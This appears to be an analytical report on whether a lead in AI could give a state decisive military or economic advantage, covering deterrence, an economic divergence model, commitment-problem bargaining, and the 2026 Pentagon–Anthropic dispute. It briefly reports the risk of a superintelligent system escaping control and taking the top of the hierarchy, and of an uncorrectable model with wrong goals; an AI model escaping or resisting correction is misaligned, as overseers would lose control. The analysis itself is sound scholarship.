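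AI may also change who has the advantage in codebreaking. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of a possible advance in cryptography that would need half a dozen experts from different fields of mathematics. States used to compete for the few people with such expertise, and trying ten thousand approaches to a hard problem cost too much. If AI systems can supply the expertise, the advantage goes to whoever has the most chips and electricity.

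It is harder to see how either of these would lead to lasting domination. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* separates capabilities that an actor can reveal and still use, such as a nuclear arsenal, from those that stop working once the victim knows about them. A secret way into a rival's network is the second kind. The leader cannot threaten to use it without giving the rival a chance to close it, so the leader has to attack to get any benefit. An attack that shut down the rival's power grid would be a disaster for its population but would leave its missiles in place.

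An AI lead is decisive against a nuclear power only if it can overcome the threat of retaliation. That threat deters an attack as long as the victim's leaders can and will order retaliation, enough weapons survive to carry it out, and the damage is more than the attacker will accept. The side with the AI lead has to remove at least one of these conditions. It could try to kill the rival's leaders before they give the order, destroy all the rival's weapons, or protect its own population with shelters or missile defences.

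Submarines make it very difficult to remove a nuclear-armed state's ability to retaliate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the worry that AI could find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a missile defence that lets nothing through. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart such attempts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Fearon seems right for the near future, because the attacker has to find nearly every submarine at about the same time and be confident beforehand of doing so, while the defender needs only a few to survive.

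Predictions about a true superintelligence are much less reliable. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people speculating about whether one could disarm a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. That is a good reason to distrust any confident answer, including yes.

Factories are also slow to build. According to construction schedules that Sytsma collected, a chip plant takes 2.5 to 6.5 years and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5. Suppose the leader's AI designs a new interceptor that takes three years to put into mass production, and a rival arrives at the same design four months later. If both build at the same speed, the rival has its interceptors four months after the leader. The leader gains only four months of production, even though a four-month lead in software might by then equal forty months of progress at today's pace. For a software lead to become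 a large lead in weapons, AI has to speed up the building too, or the leader has to start with more factories.

New weapons also require experiments, and *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes that they may fail in the field or fit badly into existing forces. AI can replace some tests with simulation, but nobody can rehearse a first strike against another country's whole submarine fleet. The leading country would therefore have to risk retaliation against its own cities while relying on a system it had never fully tested.

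In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a broader case for delay. They accept that AI is transformative, but expect the pace of its effects on society to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast capabilities improve. They reject the view that superintelligence would remove these bottlenecks. The position goes back to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet.

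This objection is strongest for the economy, where millions of firms have to change how they work and regulators have to let them. It is weaker for a cyber unit or a secret weapons programme, which a government can reorganise by order. Slow organisations hold back followers as much as leaders, so they don't close a gap by themselves. But they do delay most of the benefit of a lead, and a country with weaker models but quicker adoption could end up with the stronger economy.

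### Whether rivals could respond in time

Rivals can respond to an AI lead by copying or stealing the leader's technology, or by finding countermeasures. They could also attack before the leader is ready. How much time they have depends on the speed of AI progress. Today's models take months to train, and *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* estimates that AI would take months to years, at the fastest, to go from human level to far beyond it. Early writers on the subject imagined an AI that rewrote its own code and did this within hours or weeks. At the slower pace, several projects could be advancing at once, and none might get far ahead of the others.

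Weaker countries could also pool their efforts. Kokotajlo doubts that this would work, because AI research depends on small numbers of talented people talking face to face, so it is harder for allies to share than trade is. This objection is weaker if AI systems do most of the research, because allies can pool chips and model weights more easily than they could merge teams of scientists.

Nuclear-armed rivals don't have to respond in time, because their submarines are already at sea and the leader has to find a way around them. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally lack this protection, so an AI lead could become decisive against them much sooner than against China, Russia or the United States.

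### A model of the economic route

Enough money and time would at least partly overcome most of these obstacles. A country that became vastly richer than its rivals could afford more factories, sensors and experiments. Sytsma models whether a lead in AI would produce such wealth.

Sytsma models two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them. Each gap is the difference between the logarithms of the two sides' levels. A gap of 0 means parity, 0.7 means that the leader has twice as much as the follower, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. The gap in income per person is

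$$\Delta y = \alpha\,\Delta\kappa + (1-\alpha)(\Delta x + \Delta z)$$

Here $\Delta x$ is the technology gap, or how much more productive the leader's labour is, whether AI or human. The deployment gap, $\Delta z$, measures how much more widely the leader's economy uses AI as labour. $\Delta\kappa$ is the gap in ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, and $\alpha$, the share of income that goes to capital, is 0.3. A further gap, $\Delta h$, covers the hardware that AI runs on. Three equations describe how the gaps change:

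$$\frac{d\,\Delta x}{dt} = \phi + \lambda_x\,\Delta x + \beta\,\min(\Delta z, \Delta h)$$

$$\frac{d\,\Delta z}{dt} = \xi + \rho\,\Delta x + \lambda_z\,\Delta z - \tau\,\max(\Delta z - \Delta h,\, 0)$$

$$\frac{d\,\Delta h}{dt} = \psi + \mu\,\Delta y + \lambda_h\,\Delta h$$

The technology gap grows with the leader's head start, $\phi$, and with what the leader learns from using AI at scale, $\beta$. Only AI that the hardware can run counts towards this learning. The size of the gap also affects its growth, through $\lambda_x$. A negative $\lambda_x$ means knowledge spreads and the follower catches up; at −0.14, half the gap disappears in five years. If $\lambda_x$ is positive, the leader uses its better AI to build still better AI faster than the follower can copy it.

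The deployment gap has its own head start ($\xi$) and grows because better technology has more uses ($\rho$). It shrinks as the follower adopts AI too, so $\lambda_z$ is always negative. The last term slows the gap's growth when the leader's lead in deployment exceeds its lead in hardware. The hardware gap grows from a head start ($\psi$) and because a richer country can buy more chips and data centres ($\mu$). It shrinks as the follower builds its own, so $\lambda_h$ is negative.

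The head starts last between three months and two years and then fade. After that, whether the gaps keep growing depends on the feedback. One of three ways they can keep growing is a positive $\lambda_x$, which Sytsma likens to an intelligence explosion. Another is a flywheel, in which using AI improves it and better AI gets used more. When hardware is plentiful, the flywheel keeps the gaps growing if $\beta\rho$ is larger than $\lambda_x\lambda_z$. For example, if both gaps would otherwise shrink by about 20% a year, $\lambda_x\lambda_z$ is 0.04, so values of $\beta$ and $\rho$ just above 0.2 are enough.

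The remaining possibility is reinvestment. When hardware is scarce, a richer leader buys more of it, runs more AI, learns more and gets richer still. This loop is strong enough to widen the lead if $\beta\mu$ is larger than $\lambda_x(\lambda_h+\mu)$. A hardware shortage can therefore protect the leader as well as slow it down. Sytsma also varies how quickly ordinary capital responds to higher productivity, but when hardware is plentiful this affects only the speed of divergence.

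Since most of the results depend on $\lambda_x$, it matters where its upper limit of 0.5 comes from. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, which is a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Automated research might make this four times as fast, which adds three times the original rate. He assumes that half of software progress matters for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the extra speed survives as a lasting gap after others have copied what they can:

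$$0.25 \times 0.5 \times 3 \times 1.4 \approx 0.5$$

The quarter is a guess. Sytsma supports the half with evidence that algorithms account for 40% to 60% of improvements in frontier AI, but that is a different quantity. If a tenth of the extra speed remained, the result would be about 0.2. With the speed-up of about 1.7 that METR's figures imply for Anthropic today, the result would be about 0.12, even if no rival sped up.

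A deeper problem is that the derivation gives the rate at which a gap opens when only the leader has automated its research, but the model multiplies this rate by the existing gap. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Above that level, the model makes the gap widen faster and faster, which the derivation does not justify. With $\lambda_x$ at 0.5 and nothing else affecting the gap, a leader whose technology starts 10% better than the follower's would have technology twice as good after four years and about 180 times as good after eight.

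### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. In about 20% of runs, the system was stable and the leader's advantage faded. In 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. To reach that ratio from parity, the leader's economy would have to outgrow the follower's by about 26 percentage points a year for two decades. In the remaining runs, the gap was growing, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 1.3 times as rich as the follower.

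The self-reinforcement term was positive in 96% of the runs that reached the hundredfold gap. Almost all the other runs got there through reinvestment in hardware, and two got there through the flywheel alone. Even with self-reinforcement, the gap took about ten years on average to appear. That is much slower than Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which a lead of months is decisive, and would give rivals several years to notice and react.

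Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its research and its investment in hardware. "Ecosystem containment" limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI. The table gives results for the strongest version of each.

| | With self-reinforcement | Without |
|---|---|---|
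| Full-stack denial averts the hundredfold gap | 11.5% of cases | 92.8% of cases |
| Average delay from denial where the gap still occurs | 1.3 years | 6.9 years |
| Ecosystem containment averts the hundredfold gap | 0.8% of cases | 19.3% of cases |

The right-hand column is based on only about 80 runs, and the left-hand column depends on how strong Sytsma made the measures. Even the strongest denial lowers $\lambda_x$ by 0.06, so it can turn a positive value negative only if that value was small. Tougher measures would have done better in the model, but a country with a fifth of its rival's income probably could not impose them unless it controlled something that the leader needed and could not replace. Acting earlier helped. When the follower began before the gap had grown that large, strong denial averted about a quarter of the self-reinforcing cases.

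These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities that the real world will turn out this way. Sytsma drew each parameter independently from its range, with every value equally likely. The range for $\lambda_x$ runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of draws were positive. Given the ranges of the other parameters, every positive value makes the gap grow, so Sytsma's choice of limits guaranteed that well over half the runs would diverge. If the range had stopped at 0.10, only a quarter of the draws would have been positive.

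About 2,500 of the runs should have had a positive $\lambda_x$, and roughly 78% of those reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500 or so. The outcome in the model therefore depends mainly on whether a technology lead grows by itself after accounting for copying, which nobody has measured. Even if returns to research effort were well above 1, so that AI progress sped up, $\lambda_x$ could still be negative if rivals copied fast enough.

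The other ranges are wide too. Both $\beta$ and $\rho$ run from 0 to 1 because there is no evidence to narrow them. The range for $\mu$ corresponds to spending between 0.3% and 10% of national income on AI infrastructure, from roughly today's level to that of a wartime effort.

The model also makes assumptions that changing its parameter values cannot remove. It assumes that AI can do any work that people do, although Sytsma finds that relaxing this assumption does not necessarily prevent a decisive economic advantage. It also assumes that AI systems do what their owners want and that nobody misuses them. Each economy in the model makes a single good in competitive markets, with a fixed savings rate and one kind of hardware. The strength of the feedback is constant, but in reality catching up may well get easier as the gap grows, in which case the gap would settle at some large but finite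 size. The model leaves out alliances, wars and political reactions, and it includes trade only through the general rate at which technology spreads.

The results still count against the idea that technology always spreads fast enough to restore the balance, since reinvestment alone occasionally produced extreme divergence. But Sytsma leaves open whether wealth would lead to political or military domination.

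### Using the advantage

Bostrom distinguished having a decisive advantage from being willing to use it, but *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* counts willingness as part of the advantage. Its example is a biological weapon that would kill 99% of humanity. A terrorist group might use it but a democratic government would not, so the weapon could give the group a decisive advantage while being worthless to the government. Willingness matters less if the leader can reveal its capability safely, because rivals may then give in to the threat.

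Powerful states have often failed to gain political control over weaker opponents. Mateusz, in work at the research group Convergence Analysis, accepts that some AI technology might in theory give a superpower a decisive advantage, but doubts that the United States could get one soon enough to justify racing for it. He points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but did not achieve its aims. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have stone-age technology and have driven off every attempt at contact.

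The island is weak evidence, since no modern state has much reason to want control of it. The wars are better evidence, but mainly against the idea that a leader in AI could impose its values on another country by means it found morally acceptable. Stopping a rival from building advanced AI is a narrower aim than remaking its government, but the leader would still have to spend years inspecting or destroying data centres in a country that might have nuclear weapons.

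In international relations theory, "anarchy" is the absence of any authority above states. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with a hierarchy, with itself at the top. They doubt Aschenbrenner's plan for achieving this, which was to build a lead and then negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength. The plan seems to assume that China would not start a war to prevent this, and that the United States could then either intimidate China into accepting its terms or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator at home.

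To use its advantage, the leader must also control its AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing makes this less likely because it takes time and resources away from safety research and encourages developers to loosen restraints. A superintelligent system that escaped control could end up at the top of the hierarchy instead of the state that built it. They consider loss of control the gravest of the three risks of a race, ahead of being overtaken by a rival and provoking a war.

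A lead can matter a great deal without being decisive. Mateusz considers two scenarios in which the United States would eventually win a war against China and its partners but suffer heavy losses, or could negotiate better terms but would still have to compromise. An AI lead is more likely to produce this kind of advantage than world domination, because nuclear retaliation is hard to defeat and factories take a long time to build. The leader would still have to bargain, and its rival might expect worse terms with every month of delay.

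## Bargaining between states when power is about to shift

Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms, and much of it comes from what each side would get without a deal. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. If they fight, state A has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and the war costs each side 10. Fighting is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so both prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 to war. If A's chance of winning rises to 80%, the range becomes 70 to 90, and A can demand more without fighting.

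Delay favors a state that is growing stronger, because its weakening rival gets worse terms the longer they take to settle. Bargaining power also depends on whether a state can make promises it could not later break, since its rival values such promises. A rising state may badly need this ability, because a rival that doesn't trust it may attack while it still has the chance.

### Why states fight when a deal would be better for both

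War destroys lives and wealth, so some settlement should nearly always leave both sides better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. Part of his answer is that states hide their strength and bluff about their resolve, so each may misjudge what the other will accept. The rest is mainly the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer fails because nobody can make one side keep it once that side grows stronger.

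A commitment problem can cause a war even if each state knows exactly how strong the other is and what the other wants. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once it is weaker, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded.

Fearon's main example is Germany in 1914. German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger their ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in return for peace. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to give way, so Russia would have been tempted to push anyway, and there was no point in proposing the promise. Fearon thinks this problem made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but he doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

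### When the declining state attacks

A simplified version of Fearon's model shows how large a shift has to be. Let the benefits in dispute be worth 1 in the present period and $W$ over the whole future. The declining state would win a war now with probability $p_1$ and a war later with probability $p_2$, and the winner keeps all the benefits from then on. War costs the declining state $c$ in today's terms, whenever it happens. Attacking now is therefore worth

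$$p_1(1+W) - c$$

If the declining state waits, the most its rival can give it in the present is everything, which is worth 1. Later, the stronger rival will concede only just enough to make fighting pointless, which is $p_2W - c$. Waiting is therefore worth at most

$$1 + p_2W - c$$

The cost of war cancels out, and the declining state attacks now if

$$W(p_1 - p_2) > 1 - p_1$$

The left side is what the declining state loses in the future by waiting. The right side is the most its rival can add now to make up for that loss.

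With $p_1 = 0.8$ and $W = 1$, the declining state attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 20 percentage points. With $p_1 = 0.5$ and $W = 9$, a fall of about 5.6 points is enough. The threshold is lower in the second case because the future counts for so much that concessions in one period cannot make up for a larger fall.

Attacking now may cost more than fighting later, for instance because allies desert an aggressor. If the costs are $c_1$ now and $c_2$ later, the condition becomes

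$$W(p_1 - p_2) > 1 - p_1 + (c_1 - c_2)$$

Suppose attacking now would lose the attacker an additional tenth of everything at stake, present and future. The threshold then rises from 20 points to 40 in the first case and from 5.6 to 16.7 in the second.

The speed of a shift can matter more than its total size. Suppose each period is a year, with $p_1 = 0.5$, $W = 9$ and equal costs. If the declining state's chance of winning will fall from 50% to 30% within a year, it attacks. If the same fall takes five years, at four percentage points a year, it doesn't attack, because no single year's loss reaches the threshold. The rising state can compensate its rival as the shift proceeds. It would have to hand over 86% of the first year's benefits, but both states would prefer that to war. Faster AI research is dangerous in this model because it could make a shift that would have taken years happen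 in one.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that the same mechanism explains wars over strategic territory and wars that start because striking first gives an advantage. In each case, bargaining fails when power shifts within one period by more than the bargaining surplus, the amount the two sides save by not fighting.

The cost of war cancelled out above because the rising state later kept everything saved by avoiding war. In one of Powell's examples, the declining state makes the offers and keeps those savings itself, so the cost matters a great deal. If war destroys a fraction $d$ of the benefits and both states are very patient, the declining state attacks only if the shift in power is larger than $d/(1-d)$. If war would destroy a tenth of the benefits, the shift must be larger than about 11 percentage points. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough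 to make the declining state attack.

### From the model to AI research

AI research automation could lead a state to launch a preventive attack, meaning one to stop a rival from becoming stronger, if four conditions hold. The speed-up must be likely to cause a large shift in power toward the rival, the state must expect this shift, an early attack must be able to stop it, and the rival must be unable to credibly promise restraint.

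*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) tests these premises. This set of essays, published in September 2025 by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, discusses a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most important tasks at least as well as people.

Fearon, who wrote the chapter on nuclear weapons, doubts that the shift would be large. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and American superiority has not forced it to give them up. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear states to an auction, in which the side that cares more can outbid the other by raising the risk of nuclear war. In a conventional war, by contrast, the stronger side can win even if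 it cares less. If Fearon is right, even enormous economic growth from AI would give a state only limited leverage over a nuclear-armed rival's vital interests. The shift could be larger in a dispute over less important territory, where a threat of nuclear war is harder to believe.

The premise that the rival sees the shift coming is also doubtful. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* notes that satellite images help outsiders estimate a data centre's capacity but don't show which algorithms it runs. A rival might therefore miss a real speed-up, or attack because it wrongly suspects one. This is why Mueller, who wrote the RAND collection's chapter on preventing attacks, thinks that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how close it really is. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) gives some evidence of this from RAND exercises on how the US government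 should respond to AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage called for more aggressive responses.

An attacker could choose from many targets, including laboratories, chip factories, power supplies and researchers. It could use missiles, or cyberattacks or sabotage that the victim might struggle to trace. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a rival might expect that a limited attack on American data centres and chip plants would not escalate, and might accept the risk of escalation rather than let the United States build superintelligence.

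But one strike probably wouldn't be enough. Mueller points out that the American AI industry is too extensive to cripple with a few small physical attacks. The model also assumes that victory is permanent. If sabotage set the leader back by only a year, $W$ would cover only that year. With $p_1 = 0.5$, cutting $W$ from 9 to 1 raises the threshold from 5.6 percentage points to 50, which is the declining state's entire chance of winning.

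The premise that the leader cannot credibly promise restraint is easier to defend. *Demonstrating Restraint* gives two reasons why promises made today might not survive a large shift in power. A penalty that looks severe now may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. A country's intentions can also change, because new leaders take office or because the same leaders find they can get away with more. Making sacrifices to signal peaceful intent doesn't solve this. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack while it is still vulnerable, so it would be willing to make the same sacrifices to look harmless.

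### How much the objections matter

The model can show roughly how much the main objections weaken the case for attacking. The table starts from $p_1 = 0.5$ and $W = 9$. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for the United States and China.

| Assumption | Fall in the chance of winning needed for an attack |
|---|---|
| Basic model | 5.6 points |
| Attacking now costs more, by a tenth of everything at stake | 16.7 points |
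| The lead fades, so the shift affects only 2 of the 9 units of future value | 25 points |
| There is only a one-in-five chance that the shift will happen | 27.8 points |
| One-in-five chance, and attacking now costs more by a tenth | 83.3 points, which is impossible |

A state that attacks to prevent a shift in power is certain to suffer the harms of war, but the shift may never come, because it is uncertain how much AI will speed up AI research. The speed-up measured so far is modest and mostly at one company. A government that waits will learn more, which makes waiting attractive if it can still act later. But in a very fast speed-up, it might have to decide before the evidence is clear.

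A declining state may attack even when it is unsure how far its power will fall. Suppose it sees a one-in-five chance that its prospects of winning will drop from 50% to zero. In the model, it still attacks unless war would do it damage worth at least a fifth of everything at stake. Kreps, in the same collection, thinks uncertainty is the main danger. She expects a long period in which states cannot tell how close their rivals are to AGI, and suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer because it would make miscalculation less likely. Her argument depends heavily on the transparency, because a fast race that companies run in secret would leave rivals with the same uncertainty and less time to resolve it.

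A state that expects its rival's lead to fade has less reason to attack. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first if it expected to put the technology to better use. Damaging American laboratories would then be counterproductive, because China would want to copy their work. Espionage would make more sense, and it could help China a great deal, judging by the evidence on how quickly capabilities spread.

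Nuclear retaliation is the most important objection because it weakens the case for attacking. The leader's weapons make an attack extremely dangerous, and the declining state's own weapons limit how much worse its future can get. Fearon noted in 1995 that a declining state would have no reason to attack early if it could commit to fighting rather than accepting its rival's later demands. A secure nuclear arsenal makes that threat easier to believe, at least when a state's survival is at stake.

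But a small act of sabotage might not lead to nuclear retaliation, especially if the victim could not prove who did it. These objections are therefore much stronger against a war over AI than against cyberattacks and covert sabotage, which would be less risky for the attacker but would probably achieve less.

### What the RAND papers conclude, and later replies

Kreps and colleagues reach different conclusions. Fearon concludes that the danger of a rival getting AGI first is not great enough to justify an intensive arms race or a preemptive attack. He worries more about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Brundage, an AI policy researcher, is more alarmed by the race itself, and warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. The two views are compatible, since a frightened government could believe a rival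 was capable of a disarming strike even if such a strike had no technical chance of success.

According to Mueller, a state can try to prevent such attacks by protecting its AI industry, threatening retaliation, or making peace more attractive through reassurance and rewards. These approaches can conflict. Preparing to retaliate may make a rival feel less secure, and a state cannot fully protect its data centres while leaving them exposed as a sign of good faith. He sees fewer drawbacks in making the industry more resilient and getting better at tracing attacks, because neither threatens anyone.

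*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that affect the risk of preventive war. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analyses three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low. It also finds that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

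The simple model suggests a reason for this. A state with a monopoly becomes the declining state as soon as it expects others to catch up. If its probability of winning a war now is 90%, and $W$ is 9, it attacks to prevent that probability from falling by just 1.1 percentage points. The danger may therefore be greatest after one country has pulled ahead and knows its advantage will be brief.

Later work pays more attention to crises, though it has not overturned the finding that war is unlikely. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles. Two states could enter a confrontation both expecting to win, and one might not know that the other had already broken into its computer systems. Even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to use force. This uncertainty involves Fearon's other cause of war, private information,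 and could make a commitment problem worse.

Some strategists would use the threat of sabotage as a standing deterrent against dangerous AI projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects that idea in favour of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience, along with ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims neither to win the AI race nor to slow it down. It does not rely on a rival's promises, but it does little to reassure a rival that fears the United States.

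### Buying acceptance

A leader could try to make its rise acceptable by sharing the gains. Suppose again that $p_1 = 0.5$ and $W = 9$, and that the rival expects its chance of winning to fall to 30%. Without an enforceable promise, the rival will get at most 30% of the future benefits, so it attacks. A guaranteed share of about 44% would be enough to prevent the attack. The leader could accept this deal, since it would keep the other 56% and avoid a war. But once the leader has grown stronger, it can reduce the rival's share to 30%, and the rival knows this in advance.

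Sharing access to AI avoids this problem by making the shift in power smaller. Fearon compares such transfers to the "compensation" of classical European diplomacy, in which states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too. The leader could sell its rival chips or let it use the best models. Access over the internet is easy to cut off, so it would reassure the rival less than having chips in its own data centres or a copy of the model weights. The leader would be more reluctant to provide these, because it could not easily take them back and the rival might use them against it.

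States may be able to avoid war by making concessions gradually. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which states bargain over territory that is itself a source of military strength. In the model, they never fight if each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, but a sudden, large shift can lead to war. Handing over the weights of an automated researcher would cause such a shift, whereas the leading state could increase a rival's supply of computing power month by month.

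Sharing revenue leaves the balance of power mostly unchanged, so the leader could stop paying. Mueller says rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. This lets the leader punish its rival by withholding them, but the rival also needs a way to punish the leader.

*Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that the leader place something valuable in escrow with a third party, which would keep it if the leader broke its promise. For example, the United States could put many AI chips in a country it doesn't control and keep using them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might be able to take them back by force, but it would have to act against the host and the rival at the same time. Choosing the amount is harder, because a stake large enough to restrain a much richer future America might be more than today's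 politicians would agree to.

Oversight would let the rival check the leader's behaviour instead of taking its word. Inspectors would have to establish what the known AI systems can do and that no secret ones exist, which could require tracking much of the country's computing power. A developer could also train its models to refuse to help attack other countries. AI research automation makes this harder to guarantee, because models help build their successors and every new generation would have to keep the refusal. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that making the refusal permanent could be dangerous, since people might then be unable to correct a model with the wrong goals.

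The timing of an offer affects whether a rival will believe it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Aschenbrenner's plan to negotiate from a position of strength. Under this plan, the United States would wait until it was clearly winning, then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. But by then, China would have little power to punish a broken promise. China would also have the most reason to attack in the months before the offer, when it could see that it was losing. The promise would be more believable if the United States made it while China could still punish a breach.

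*Demonstrating Restraint* points out that a rival may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether the United States would abuse it. Given these doubts, an offer that only partly reassures the rival may be enough to make waiting better than war, and the reassurance may only need to last until the rival catches up.

An American government would struggle to make most of these offers alone, because private companies own the leading models and much of the computing power. Mueller notes that Chinese leaders may doubt whether Washington could control an AGI that an American company had built. If they do, they will have little reason to trust Washington's promises until it has reached an agreement with the companies.

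## Bargaining between governments and AI companies

In 2026 the US government twice tried to force Anthropic to accept its terms, once over how the military could use the company's models and once over who could use them.

### What each side holds

A frontier developer has bargaining power because it has its models, the people who know how to build the next one, and private knowledge of how fast its research is going. It can also refuse to sell, but that does little about software the customer already runs. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) accepts Anthropic's unrebutted evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a Claude model once the military has installed it. Anthropic could still withhold its next model, and faster progress makes that threat more valuable because the installed model falls behind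 sooner.

A government has more bargaining tools than a company. It passes laws, awards contracts, grants security clearances, decides what companies may export, and can hold up permits for data centres and the power plants that supply them. In an emergency, the American president can use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies fill government orders ahead of others. Most of these tools work only for the government of the country where the company and its chips are located. Britain and Japan can regulate how Anthropic sells Claude to their citizens, but neither can order it to hand over a model.

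How much either side can demand depends on its alternatives. Suppose a government values the leading company's model at 100 and the best rival's at 90. It loses 10 by walking away, so it won't concede much. If the leader pulls so far ahead that the rival's model is worth only 40 to the government, it loses 60 by walking away. The company may lose only its profit on the contract, say 5. But a government, unlike an ordinary customer, can also punish the company in markets unrelated to the contract.

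The political scientists Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl have a general theory of this relationship, which they call the governor's dilemma. Those who govern often need an intermediary with skills they lack, such as a militia or a contractor. The more competent the intermediary, the harder it is to supervise or replace, and so to control. Tighter control reduces competence, because rules stop the intermediary from using its judgement and the best candidates may turn the job down. The governor therefore has to give up some competence to get more control, or the reverse.

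### The Pentagon and the supply-chain designation

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI makes possible.

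On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would declare the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that the military cannot do without it, but both put pressure on Anthropic because either would hurt the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

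Accounts differ on when the designation happened because it came in stages. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to make the designation. The designation dates from 3 March, when Hegseth signed the formal determination. Anthropic received his letter the next day. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), no American company had received such a designation before.

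Hegseth relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin heard one in California, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided the other in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
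| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: exclusion lawful, by two votes to one |

Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon praised Claude and granted the company a top-secret clearance. The government's only justification was a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, an under secretary, called Anthropic hostile. Two days after writing it, and one day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin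 also found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, but she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. The majority pointed out that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation overseas.

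The other main issue was the meaning of the statute. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to require no bad motive and "deny" to mean simply declining to allow something. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had been worried about deliberate subversion through deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a security risk just by being willing and able to enforce its own terms.

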